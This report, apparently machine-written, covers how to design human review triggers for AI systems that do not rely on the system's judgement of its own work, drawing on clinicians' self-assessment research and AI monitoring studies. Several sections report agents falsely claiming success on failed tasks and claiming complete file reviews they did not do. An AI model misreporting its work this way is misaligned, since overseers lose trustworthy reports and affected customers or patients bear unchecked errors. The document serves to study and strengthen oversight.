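# Designing human review triggers that do not depend on an AI system's judgement of itself

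## The decision to send a case to a person

A review trigger is a condition that sends a case from an AI system to a person. Organisations need such triggers wherever an AI system does work that somebody must answer for, such as auditing patient records, issuing refunds, sorting correspondence or writing code. The handover is an escalation only if the person who receives the case can change or stop the outcome.

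A common design leaves much of the decision to the system, which works alone when its confidence is high and asks for help when it is low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building AI agents (systems that act through software tools), gives a typical rule: the agent escalates if its probability of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set budget. Anyone can check the last two conditions from outside the system. The first usually depends on the system's estimate of its own work, and if that estimate is wrong in the same cases as the work, the condition won't trigger a review when one is needed. Clinicians have a similar problem, since their ratings of themselves agree only weakly with outside measures.

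### Four possible results

A trigger either flags a case or lets it pass, and the output is either right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases a month, 300 of its outputs are wrong, and its reviewers can read 1,500 cases. Suppose also that its triggers flag exactly 1,500 cases, including 180 of those with wrong outputs.

| | Output wrong | Output right | Total |
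|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 1,320 | 1,500 |
| Unflagged | 120 | 8,380 | 8,500 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The trigger exists to catch the 180 outputs that are flagged and wrong, though a reviewer still has to notice what is wrong with them. The 1,320 that are flagged and right take time to read and are delayed somewhat. The service saves labour on the 8,380 that are unflagged and right. The remaining 120 are missed errors, outputs that are wrong but unflagged, and they reach a customer or a patient without anyone checking them.

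The capture rate is the share of all wrong outputs that the triggers send to review, which in the table is 180 out of 300, or 60%. The review load is the number of cases people must read in a given period, here 1,500 a month. If those 1,500 cases were chosen at random, they would include about 45 of the wrong outputs. A perfect trigger would send all 300 to review and leave room for 1,200 other cases, so at this review load, better trigger design can raise the number from about 45 to at most 300.

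Missed errors are dangerous partly because they are hard to notice. Someone opening unflagged cases at random would read about 70 for every error found. The review desk's own figures don't show how many errors were missed. Its staff count 180 errors, and they would count the same number whether the service had made 180 in all (a capture rate of 100%) or 900 (a capture rate of 20%). Telling these apart requires knowing how many errors are in the unread cases, so a quiet month at the desk may mean that the system is working well or that the trigger is missing errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer a refund has gone through when the database holds no record of it. A crash or a refusal would have alerted someone, but this customer goes away satisfied, and the fault is discovered only after the damage has built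 up.

The meaning of an error percentage depends on the total it refers to. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), a paper on sorting legal cases, uses "caught-error rate" for what this report calls the capture rate, and "escaped-error rate" for missed errors as a share of all cases. The invented service misses 120 errors, which are 40% of its errors but only 1.2% of all its cases, so the escaped-error rate alone can sound reassuring.

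*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a review percentage does not define an operating policy without the expected number of human cases. Flagging 15% may suit the reviewers at 10,000 cases a month, but at 20,000 it produces too many for them to handle. The percentage flagged can also vary widely under the same score threshold. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic under eight reasonable set-ups, all between 68.2% and 70.3% accurate. A rule to review any output with a score below 0.99 flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up. For the invented service, that would mean anywhere from 90 to 4,100 cases a month.

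The set-up with the fewest flags had the model write out its reasoning before answering. Its unflagged outputs were 68.7% accurate, against 68.5% for the whole set, so the trigger made almost no difference. Yorke's procedure took the confidence score from one position in the output, which in that set-up may come before the final answer. The problem may therefore be where the score was taken rather than the model's confidence, but a service using the same procedure would have had the same ineffective trigger.

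### What a system reports about its own work

Self-assessment is any judgement that a system or person makes of its own work. AI systems do this in four main ways: stating their confidence, pausing to ask, reviewing their output and reporting that a task is done. A designer can attach a trigger to any of these.

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to use because it is already a number. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and required a percentage confidence with each answer. Google's Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. No threshold can separate right from wrong answers that have the same stated confidence, so a trigger that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would miss every wrong answer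 given at 100%.

Pausing to ask looks more promising because it responds to the task at hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), obtaining missing credentials or access (12%) and getting approval (11%). These are mostly questions about what the user wants or what the agent lacks, and an agent that has misunderstood the task without any sign of difficulty has no such question to ask. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

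A model can misjudge its own work even when it has the finished output to inspect. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote fixes for software faults and then rated whether the fixes were correct. When the fixes appeared in a fresh conversation as text from a user, models rated a working fix above a broken one in 99 of 100 random pairs. When they rated fixes in the same conversation where they had just written them, the figure fell to between 89 and 92. Ratings rose most for the broken fixes. Telling a model that it was the author did not produce the effect, so a designer cannot test for it by adding a line to the prompt.

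A report of completion is the weakest of the four, yet many workflows treat it as final. In Advani's data, agents had claimed success in 45% of failed airline customer-service tasks and 48% of failed retail ones. Among coding agents that recorded an explicit verdict on their own failed tasks, 75.8% of the verdicts were "success", excluding two agent designs that recorded success whenever they finished, regardless of the result. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a test of agents doing computer-aided design, the agents declared themselves done on 153 of 156 attempts. In 22 of those, the result was a valid solid shape that failed at least one check of its content, the sort of error a glance at the screen does not reveal.

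A trigger based on a model's confidence can miss errors because the cause of an error often makes the confidence high as well. If a model misreads a rule about refunds, the misreading produces both the wrong refund and high confidence in it, and asking the model to check its answer may only repeat the misreading. This is a shared failure, an error that two checks both miss for the same reason. Self-assessment works when the model is wrong and its confidence is low, so it is worth keeping. But it tends to fail in the cases where nothing else about the output would prompt a second look.

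### Calibration and discrimination

How useful a score is as a trigger depends on its calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives 90% confidence to a hundred answers and ninety are right, it is calibrated at that level. A score discriminates well if it ranks right outputs above wrong ones. If two right outputs score 0.8 and 0.7 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.5, the scores are poorly calibrated, but they rank the outputs perfectly, and a threshold of 0.65 separates the right from the wrong.

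The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often that bet would win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The pairs of software fixes above describe the same measure.

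A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated without ranking any case above another. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. The invented service could do the same by giving each of its 10,000 outputs a confidence of 97%, since 97% of them are correct. A review threshold at or below 97% would then flag no outputs, and a higher one would flag them all. If reviewers picked 1,500 of these equally scored cases, they would find about 45 errors, the same as with random selection.

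Conversely, a model can rank cases correctly but give the wrong probabilities. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives a hypothetical example of patients with predicted risks of 7% and 1% whose observed risks are 70% and 10%. *Calibration*, an article on medical prediction, criticizes researchers in that field for checking calibration far less often than discrimination. According to Yona and colleagues, work on language models has instead focused on how well calibrated the models can be.

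Discrimination matters more than calibration when reviewers can read only a fixed number of cases, because the order of the cases determines which errors are among the 1,500 they read. Calibration matters when a designer takes the scores at face value to set the cutoff ("review everything below 95%") or wants to forecast how many errors remain among the unflagged cases. Stretching or shrinking the whole scale can correct calibration, but it doesn't change the order of the cases, so the AUROC stays the same.

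When a model's confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones, filtering out errors also removes many valid answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% by withholding the less confident answers lost 52% of the valid ones too. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature on factual questions, the loss was still about 28%. In a service with human review, those valid answers would go to reviewers instead of being discarded.

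Chatrath and colleagues found that stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.563 and 0.711, but these scores were almost unrelated to how accurate each system was. A system with 72.8% accuracy needed people to review 39.2% of cases to meet a reliability target. Another with 72.5% accuracy needed review of only 29.6% to meet the same target, because its stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were correct. Both review rates assume that reviewers correctly decide 90% of the cases they receive.

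### Sources of a trigger, by distance from the model

If self-assessment is weak because it shares causes with the error, it makes sense to order triggers by how independent their source is of the model's own judgement. The model's statements are the least independent source, followed by its scores corrected by outcomes, another model, records and rules, people, and finally chance. More independent triggers are not necessarily better, and each step towards independence raises cost or lowers precision, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be wrong.

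An organisation can keep an AI system's scores and use outcomes to decide which scores send a case to a person. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study systems in which one component answers and a second, the verifier, scores the answer. The verifier may give a high score to an answer that does not meet the organisation's standard, such as a financial figure from the wrong year. In their method, experts judge a sample of outputs, and those judgements determine the score an answer needs to be released without review. As the judgements accumulated, the share of financial questions released without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, with errors in about 1.20% of released answers. The method requires expert time before it saves any, and even at the end about three-quarters of the questions still went to a person.

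A different model may make different mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of them, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from the second model's ability as from its being different. The experiment was also small. Giving the same model new prompts does not replace using a second model. On 191 questions, all eight of Yorke's set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one.

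The second model can also be simple. Advani trained a text classifier on tasks whose real outcome was known. By flagging 10% of the tasks, it caught 72% of the false claims of success, though half of its flags were false alarms.

Checks against records and rules, such as whether a database contains the refund or a payment is over the limit, do not depend on anyone's confidence. In *Done Is Not Correct*, silent failures fell from 22 to 5 in 156 attempts when the design agents had to measure their work before declaring it finished. However, many tasks leave no record that settles whether the answer was right. Rules about the kind of case are easier to apply but less precise. A rule that sends every irreversible action to a person will send many correct ones.

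People outside the system, such as customers, patients and staff, know things that are not in any record. A customer, for example, knows that a refund never came. But they often find out only after the output has taken effect, and someone has to receive and read their reports.

Random selection is the trigger most independent of the AI system's judgement, because it cannot share a blind spot with anything. It also has the lowest precision, finding about three errors for every hundred cases read in the hypothetical service, which rules it out as the main way of finding errors. It is useful for sampling the cases that would otherwise go unread.

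A trigger's place in this order depends on where its information comes from, which its label may not show. A rule that flags refunds above $500 belongs with records only if it reads the amount from a record the model didn't write. If it reads the amount from the model's summary, it inherits the model's mistakes, and a $5,000 refund that the model entered as $50 passes unflagged.

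## How well clinicians judge themselves, and what outside information adds

Doctors refer a patient or ask a colleague when they don't feel able to treat the patient themselves, much as an AI agent might ask for help when its confidence is low. Their profession also expects them to notice gaps in their own knowledge and choose courses to fill them. Both practices assume that doctors can judge their own work, and researchers in medical education have spent decades checking that assumption against outside measures.

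### Self-ratings against outside measures

In *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006) systematically reviewed studies that compared clinicians' ratings of themselves with an external measure, such as a practical exam, an audit of patient charts or a supervisor's rating. They screened 725 articles and kept 17. Three of the 17 studies used two external measures, which made 20 comparisons. Self-ratings had little or no relationship with the external measure, or an inverse one, in 13 comparisons, and a positive relationship in the other seven.

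In the study with the clearest inverse result, 93 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence at injecting a knee joint, and observers scored them as they injected a simulated one. The correlation was −0.25 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship), so the more confident clinicians tended to do slightly worse. A hospital that supervised only the least confident would, on average, have supervised the better injectors. When 62 residents (doctors in specialist training) rated their skill at appraising research articles and then took a test, the correlation was 0.15, too weak to be statistically significant.

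One of the positive results came from a study of 178 American primary care and emergency doctors. Those who felt more comfortable diagnosing smallpox did better on written cases and photographs of the disease, with an odds ratio of 2.2, where 1 would mean no relationship. But the count of seven positive comparisons may be too high, because it includes a study of 55 Canadian primary care doctors in which those who thought themselves more sensitive to patients' hidden emotions were significantly less accurate at recognising depression and anxiety.

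Several studies found that the least skilled and the most confident clinicians judged themselves least accurately. When 311 family medicine residents predicted their exam results, those who scored in the lowest quarter predicted poorly. Clinicians could also overlook gaps across a whole type of work. Seventeen British general practitioners with extra training in children's palliative care could identify what they needed to learn in biomedical subjects, but they missed eight of their 11 most highly rated needs, which concerned matters such as ethics, communication and teamwork.

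Davis and colleagues did not combine the results in a meta-analysis, because the studies measured different skills in different ways. Many of the studies were also weak. Only one reported keeping its external assessors unaware of the self-ratings, and nine did not usefully describe the people who declined to take part. Counting 13 comparisons against seven gives a study of 12 residents as much weight as one of 414 doctors. It also hides how uncertain each result is. With 62 participants, a measured correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.4. The review is good evidence that self-ratings are an unreliable guide to competence, but not of how unreliable they are.

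As a rough guide to how closely self-ratings match external ratings, Davis and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis of students in medicine, law, engineering and other fields, which found an average correlation of 0.39. In a later review, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) agree that doctors' self-assessments predict their performance only weakly to moderately, and add that doctors often err towards overconfidence. One reason may be that doctors often don't learn of their mistakes, since a misdiagnosed patient may recover anyway, go to another hospital or die.

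Fraundorf and colleagues attribute weak performers' poor self-judgement to the same faulty knowledge that causes their mistakes. A student who has learned the wrong rule for factoring equations, for example, will check the answer with that same rule.

Part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact, however. Any rating contains some chance error, so people who score lowest on one measure will tend to score closer to the average on another, including their self-rating. Lipsett, Harris and Downing (2011), in *Resident Self-Other Assessor Agreement*, compared the self-ratings of 62 surgical residents with ratings by nurses, peers and senior doctors. They argue that the gaps among the weakest residents, especially in behaviour such as teamwork, were too large for chance error to explain.

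Their figures support this only in part. Residents in the lowest quarter overrated themselves by a total of 5.14 points across the specific skills compared with nurses' ratings, but by only 0.39 compared with senior doctors'. Those in the top quarter underrated themselves by two points or more compared with every group's ratings, as expected from the artefact. The weakest residents' apparent error depended heavily on who rated them, and a designer who scores a model against human reviewers should expect the score to depend heavily on who the reviewers are. Residents at every level also overrated themselves when they gave a single overall rating, though most underrated their specific skills.

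### Overall ability and the case at hand

An overall rating sums up many cases, but a review trigger has to pick out individual ones. *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty* illustrates the difference with questions clinicians might ask themselves. Many medical researchers use "self-monitoring" for judgements about the case at hand, such as "Do I need to check this?", and "self-assessment" for broader questions, such as whether one's understanding of best practice needs refreshing.

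Davis and colleagues mostly measured the broader kind of self-assessment. They excluded studies of doctors' beliefs about their patients' condition, and most of the studies they kept asked clinicians to rate a skill or predict a test score. The correlations also compare clinicians with one another, so they can be low even if every clinician knows which of their own cases need review. For example, one doctor might rate herself nine out of ten and another rate himself six, even though both are right in 80% of cases and refer exactly the cases they would have got wrong.

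Eva and Regehr ran experiments that separated the ability to notice a doubtful answer from the ability to estimate an overall score, beginning with *Knowing When to Look It Up* (2007). They told participants to answer general knowledge questions only when confident and to defer the rest. Participants then guessed at the deferred questions so that the researchers could score every item. They took longer over the questions they got wrong and tended to defer the ones they would have got wrong. When they chose between subject areas, the order of their choices fitted their accuracy. But their estimates of how many questions they would get right overall bore little relation to their scores.

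Medical students show a similar ability on medical questions. In *Influences on medical students' self-regulated learning after test completion*, Agrawal, Norman and Eva (2012) gave 67 students a multiple-choice test under the same kind of instruction. The students were right on 71% of the questions they chose to answer and 40% of those they deferred.

Deferring a question is much like escalating a case, so these figures show how many errors a trigger of this quality would catch. At those accuracies, deferring 20% of the questions would have caught about a third of the students' errors, and deferring half would have caught about two-thirds. Random selection would have caught 20% and 50%, so the students' judgement was useful. But 29% of the answers they were willing to give were still wrong, and few services could release answers with that error rate without review.

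Knowing more may not make people better at judging their own answers. *Self-monitoring accuracy does not increase throughout undergraduate medical education* reports that students judged their answers to individual questions well, though imperfectly, and got no better at it after the first semester, despite large differences in how much they knew. Similarly, Chatrath and colleagues found that a model's accuracy was almost unrelated to how well its confidence picked out its errors. For practising experts, *Slowing down when you should* (2007) treats self-monitoring as a central part of expertise, which partly means working quickly by habit and switching to deliberate analysis when a case requires it.

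Noticing difficulty works less well when a wrong answer feels easy. Fraundorf and colleagues explain that people cannot directly inspect how strong their knowledge is, so they infer it from cues such as how readily an answer comes to mind. These cues usually make people more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, but on some very hard questions, where the most common answer is wrong, the more confident answers are less likely to be correct. Warning people that ease can mislead them and asking them to disregard it only partly removes the effect. Instructions that tell a model to be careful about overconfidence might have a similar limit, though that would need testing.

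Fraundorf and colleagues report that people sometimes fail to ask for help even when their confidence is low, perhaps because asking takes time and may make colleagues or supervisors think less of them. Most of the experiments remove this obstacle, because deferring a question on a screen isn't embarrassing. These experiments also present participants with each problem, whereas a doctor on a ward may miss a diagnosis because they didn't realise there was a question to answer.

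### What people do with outside information

Davis and colleagues concluded that medicine may need to rely more on external assessment. Sargeant, Armson and colleagues (2010), in *The Processes and Dimensions of Informed Self-Assessment*, studied how people combine outside information with their own impressions. In 2008 they held 17 focus groups with 85 students or trainees and 49 practising doctors from eight programmes in Canada, the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium. All the programmes had formal activities meant to inform self-assessment, such as portfolios, audits of patient charts or structured feedback from colleagues.

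The resulting model of informed self-assessment has five components. People draw on sources of information, interpret it and respond to it. Conditions such as the working climate and the credibility of the feedback affect these three steps, and tensions between competing pieces of information occur throughout.

The outside information came from people such as supervisors, peers, other staff and patients, and from processes such as exams, audits and clinical guidelines. The inside information was mostly feelings. Doctors described hunches and a vague discomfort that suggested they had missed something. One family doctor, phoned at night about a delivery, was afraid because they did not know what to do, and took the fear as a sign to stop delivering babies.

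Trainees often found feedback missing or unhelpful, and practising doctors had few direct sources of it. One doctor was reassured that many patients had stayed for 25 years. That is weak evidence of good care, because patients who fared badly may have left or may not know that anything went wrong. Similarly, a month in which few cases reach human reviewers is weak evidence of a good trigger, because the trigger may have missed cases that needed review.

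Participants did not always use the information they received. Some were unhappy with criticism at first but then accepted it and worked on the weakness. Others ignored or rejected feedback that contradicted their own view. One doctor who failed an insurance company's audit blamed an unusual set of patients and the use of paper charts. The objection may have been fair, but it meant that the audit did not change the doctor's opinion of their own work.

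Mann and colleagues (2011) examined these conflicts more closely in *Tensions in informed self-assessment*. They used the same focus groups, so their findings are not independent confirmation. Participants wanted feedback but feared that it would contradict their view of themselves. Colleagues wanted to give honest feedback but also to stay on good terms. Formal schemes could turn into what participants called "playing the evaluation game". In Sargeant and colleagues' account, a trainee described supervisors who asked what score to put down and then ticked the boxes. A record produced this way looks like outside information but adds nothing to the trainee's own opinion.

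Neither analysis measured whether outside information made anyone's self-assessment more accurate, and Davis and colleagues found only modest evidence that it does. In the joint-injection study, training and feedback brought confidence slightly closer to skill, but overconfidence persisted. Training in a hospital-wide hand-washing programme did strengthen the match between the technique staff reported and the technique observers saw. Outside checks are therefore more useful for catching errors than for improving self-assessment. A chart audit, for example, can find a wrong prescription whether or not the doctor who wrote it gets better at judging their own work.

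### What carries over to AI systems

The distinction between overall ability and performance on a particular case also applies to AI models. Even if a model correctly describes itself as good at refunds, that does not help anyone find the refund it got wrong. Overall measures are useful for deciding which kinds of work the system should do unaided. The doctor who gave up deliveries made that decision about a whole class of cases, and an organisation can make it for a model using test results rather than the model's judgement of itself.

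Separating judgement from the work may also help AI systems, as it does people. Fraundorf and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people's predictions of what they would remember had a correlation of 0.42 with later performance when made straight after studying, and 0.75 when made after a delay, once the fresh material no longer filled their minds. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their software fixes more accurately in a new conversation than in the one where they had written them, though the causes may be quite different.

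Other human cues have no obvious counterpart in AI systems. People slow down on questions they get wrong, but a model's response time depends largely on the length of its output and the load on the servers. A model's written expressions of doubt are easy to mistake for the unease a doctor feels, but whether they accompany errors would have to be tested for each model.

A model is much easier to test than a clinician. Fourteen of the 17 studies that Davis and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 100 participants, and most clinicians would not sit through thousands of cases. A model can work through them in a day or so, and it can be given the same case repeatedly in fresh conversations, with no memory of its earlier answers. More answers give a more precise estimate. If a model is right 90% of the time when it reports being sure, an estimate from 50 such answers may be off by about eight percentage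 points either way, compared with less than one point for 5,000 answers.

A large test of one model still tests only one judge. A model that is wrong about a drug can repeat the mistake in every case it handles, at every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor who is wrong endangers their own patients, and a colleague who knows better may spot the mistake. A large test also doesn't supply the feedback that doctors lack in daily practice. Test cases come with known answers, but in live use somebody has to find out what happened to the patient or the refund.

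A model has no career or reputation to protect, at least not in the human sense, so the embarrassment that keeps a trainee from asking for help should not stop it from asking. Its training or instructions still might, for example if a company tells it to resolve as many cases as possible without staff. The people who build, sell and run the system do have reputations to protect, and a team that has promised savings from less review has a motive to explain away a bad audit, as the doctor with the paper charts did. The tensions that Mann and colleagues found within clinicians may reappear in the organisation around the model, so whoever collects the outside information should be free to report bad news.

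Clinicians and AI models differ most in how quickly they change. Clinicians usually learn and forget over months or years, so a careful assessment of a surgeon in March is still informative in June. A supplier can replace a model overnight, and the organisation using it can rewrite the model's instructions in an afternoon. Yorke's set-ups showed that the same model, configured differently, can put a very different share of cases below a confidence threshold. A test of a model's self-assessment applies to the version and instructions tested, so if either changes, the organisation has to test again before relying on the earlier result.

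## Testing a model's self-assessment before relying on it

A confidence score is useful as a review trigger only if low scores tend to go with wrong outputs. A designer can check this before the system goes live by comparing the model's score for each case with whether its output was correct. Most of the work is establishing the correct answers.

### The test, step by step

The test cases should come from the task the system will do, in roughly the mix it will encounter, and the designer needs a source other than the model for the correct outcomes. That source might be the payment ledger for refunds, or the judgement of experienced clinicians for clinical audits. Chatrath and colleagues have the organisation define success in advance, because a correct verdict may still be unacceptable if the agent cites no evidence for it.

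The designer then runs the model on the cases with the same version, instructions and tools that will be used in practice, and records its self-assessment in the form the trigger will read. Running the cases more than once shows how much the results vary by chance. When Yorke ran one set-up five times without changing anything, 5.4% of the questions received a different label at least once.

The number of wrong outputs in the test matters more than the number of cases. If 72% of 100 wrong outputs carry high confidence, the true share could be about nine percentage points higher or lower. With seven wrong outputs, the margin is over 30 points. A service that gets 3% of its cases wrong needs about 3,300 test cases to produce 100 wrong outputs.

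To measure calibration, the designer sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band. This error doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so the designer should also subtract overall accuracy from average confidence. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

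Neither measure gives the share of wrong outputs that would score above the threshold and pass without review, so the designer has to count them. Suppose a test of 3,000 cases contains 90 errors, and the model gives 2,700 of the cases a confidence of 90% or more. If 60 of the errors are among those 2,700, the high-confidence outputs are 97.8% correct, but a trigger that sends only cases below 90% to review would miss two-thirds of the errors.

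This count has to be read together with the review load. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, notes that a rarely confident grader makes few confident errors but also leaves few judgements to accept without review. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies defects on industrial surfaces. Sending every image below 90% confidence to a person meant reviewing 237 of the 270 test images, which included both of the system's errors. A random selection of 237 images would have included both errors about 77% of the time.

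*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a threshold for review from the costs of errors and reviews. If an error costs L, a review costs c, and the probability that a case is still wrong after review is r, review is worthwhile when the probability that the output is right is below 1 − r − c/L. For example, if a review costs $10 and leaves 1% of cases wrong, the threshold is 97% when an error costs $500 but 79% when an error costs $50. The rule requires a true probability, so a designer who uses raw confidence scores is relying on those scores being calibrated.

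A threshold that did well on one set of cases may partly have been lucky, so Chatrath and colleagues freeze the chosen rule and test it on cases that were not used to choose it. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy on one group of villages gave 98.7% on another. The error rate was therefore 1.3% instead of 1%, or about 30% more errors than planned.

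Finally, the designer should repeat the calculation for each type of case. Chatrath and colleagues' agents could return four kinds of verdict, with success rates of 85.6%, 65.7%, 54.4% and 33.6%. Average stated confidence fell much less, from 89.4% for the most reliable kind to 79.7% for the least. An organisation that looked only at the overall figures would not know that one kind of verdict was usually wrong.

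### Coding agents that predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 100 tasks randomly chosen from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of demanding software problems. The required changes averaged 107 lines across about four files. Three models attempted the tasks, and a second agent estimated the probability that each attempt would succeed.

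The assessor and the worker shared a base model, which kept differences in ability out of the comparison but meant that both could fail in the same ways. The assessor could read the code but not the test results. It gave estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished fix. In another version, it had to look for bugs in the fix before giving its estimate.

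| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

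Every average prediction was far above the actual success rate. The AUROCs are a bigger problem for a designer, because an overconfident model can still rank its work well. They were close to chance after the work, when a review trigger would normally operate. In this standard post-task review, 72% of the predictions for failed tasks gave a probability of success of 70% or more.

All three models ranked tasks by chance of success slightly more accurately before the work than after it, although they had less information beforehand. The differences were not statistically significant, but seeing a plausible fix may lead the assessor to overestimate the chance of success. On one web browser task, the assessor first estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy fix, but the fix failed.

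Confidence estimates tended to fall as the work went on, in 71% of cases for GPT and 97% for Claude. They fell by about the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed, so a trigger based on falling confidence would have flagged both alike. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 halfway.

Asking the assessor to look for bugs cut the share of failed tasks with high predictions of success from 72% to 45%, at roughly twice the cost per task. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so they ranked the tasks no better than before. Rescaling the estimates using known results would have improved GPT's calibration more. Estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones for Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8). A larger drop on failed tasks helps a review trigger, but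 with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

The small sample limits the other results too. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of GPT's assessments after the work runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so Kaddour and colleagues cannot rule out a moderately useful signal. Newer models have since replaced all three models. An agent rating its own fix at the end of a job might do worse than these results suggest, because the assessor worked in a fresh session, and Khullar and colleagues found that models rate their work less accurately in the conversation where they produced it.

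### Reports of work that was never done

When an agent reports that it has finished, a designer can check the report against the record of what the agent did, even without knowing whether the work was correct. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, using a test called OverclaimBench. They gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. Each model did each job 20 times, except one model that refused three of the jobs, for a total of 1,140 runs.

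The files were small enough for every model to read at once, and a file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file uncovered in 774 runs (67.9%). They disclosed the gap in 152 of these runs, did not mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. Overall, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were therefore misleading, with rates from 59% to 96% across models.

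Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but anyone reading their reports would know more checking was needed.

By these counts, sending a run to a person whenever the agent admitted a gap would have caught about 20% of the incomplete reviews. It would have flagged 13% of all runs, and those runs accounted for 22% of the missed defects, which is somewhat better than random selection. An admission is worth acting on, but the absence of one is poor evidence that the agent did the work.

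The rates would probably be lower on easier work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and while developing the jobs they tested them mainly on one company's model. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, they either required the agents to delegate to other agents or forbade them to. Delegation made coverage more complete, but when a delegated review was still incomplete, the report omitted that fact at least 83% of the time for every model.

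### Confidence and the willingness to answer

A model's stated confidence may partly measure something other than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions from up to four benchmarks and rate their confidence in each answer. Kumaran told each model only afterwards that it could commit to the answer, which a fictitious user would see, or withdraw it and reply that it did not know.

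The confidence ratings predicted this later decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Their AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.51 to 0.77 across models, benchmarks and ways of asking, and their AUROC for the decision was 0.16 higher on average.

Such a gap could arise even if confidence measures nothing except correctness, because a model that commits whenever its confidence is high enough will make decisions that its confidence predicts very well. To test this explanation, Kumaran used the probability that a model assigned internally to its chosen option. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, this probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80. Kumaran then removed from stated confidence whatever it shared with the internal probability. What remained still predicted the decision to commit (a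 median AUROC of 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The internal probability was a less reliable benchmark for models that reason at length, so this part of the argument is weaker for them.

A model that states high confidence and then doesn't ask for help has therefore given closer to one piece of evidence than two. A designer who checks only that the model escalates its low-confidence cases may find that confidence and escalation agree well, but learn little about the model's errors. The decision to withdraw an answer was still informative, because every model withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones.

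*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a model cannot give the right answer. It tested five models, some of them small or several years old, on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The first test added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Confidence barely changed, with GPT-4o's average falling from 90.9% to 89.5% under the strongest warning. That was partly reasonable, because the questions themselves had not changed and accuracy didn't fall.

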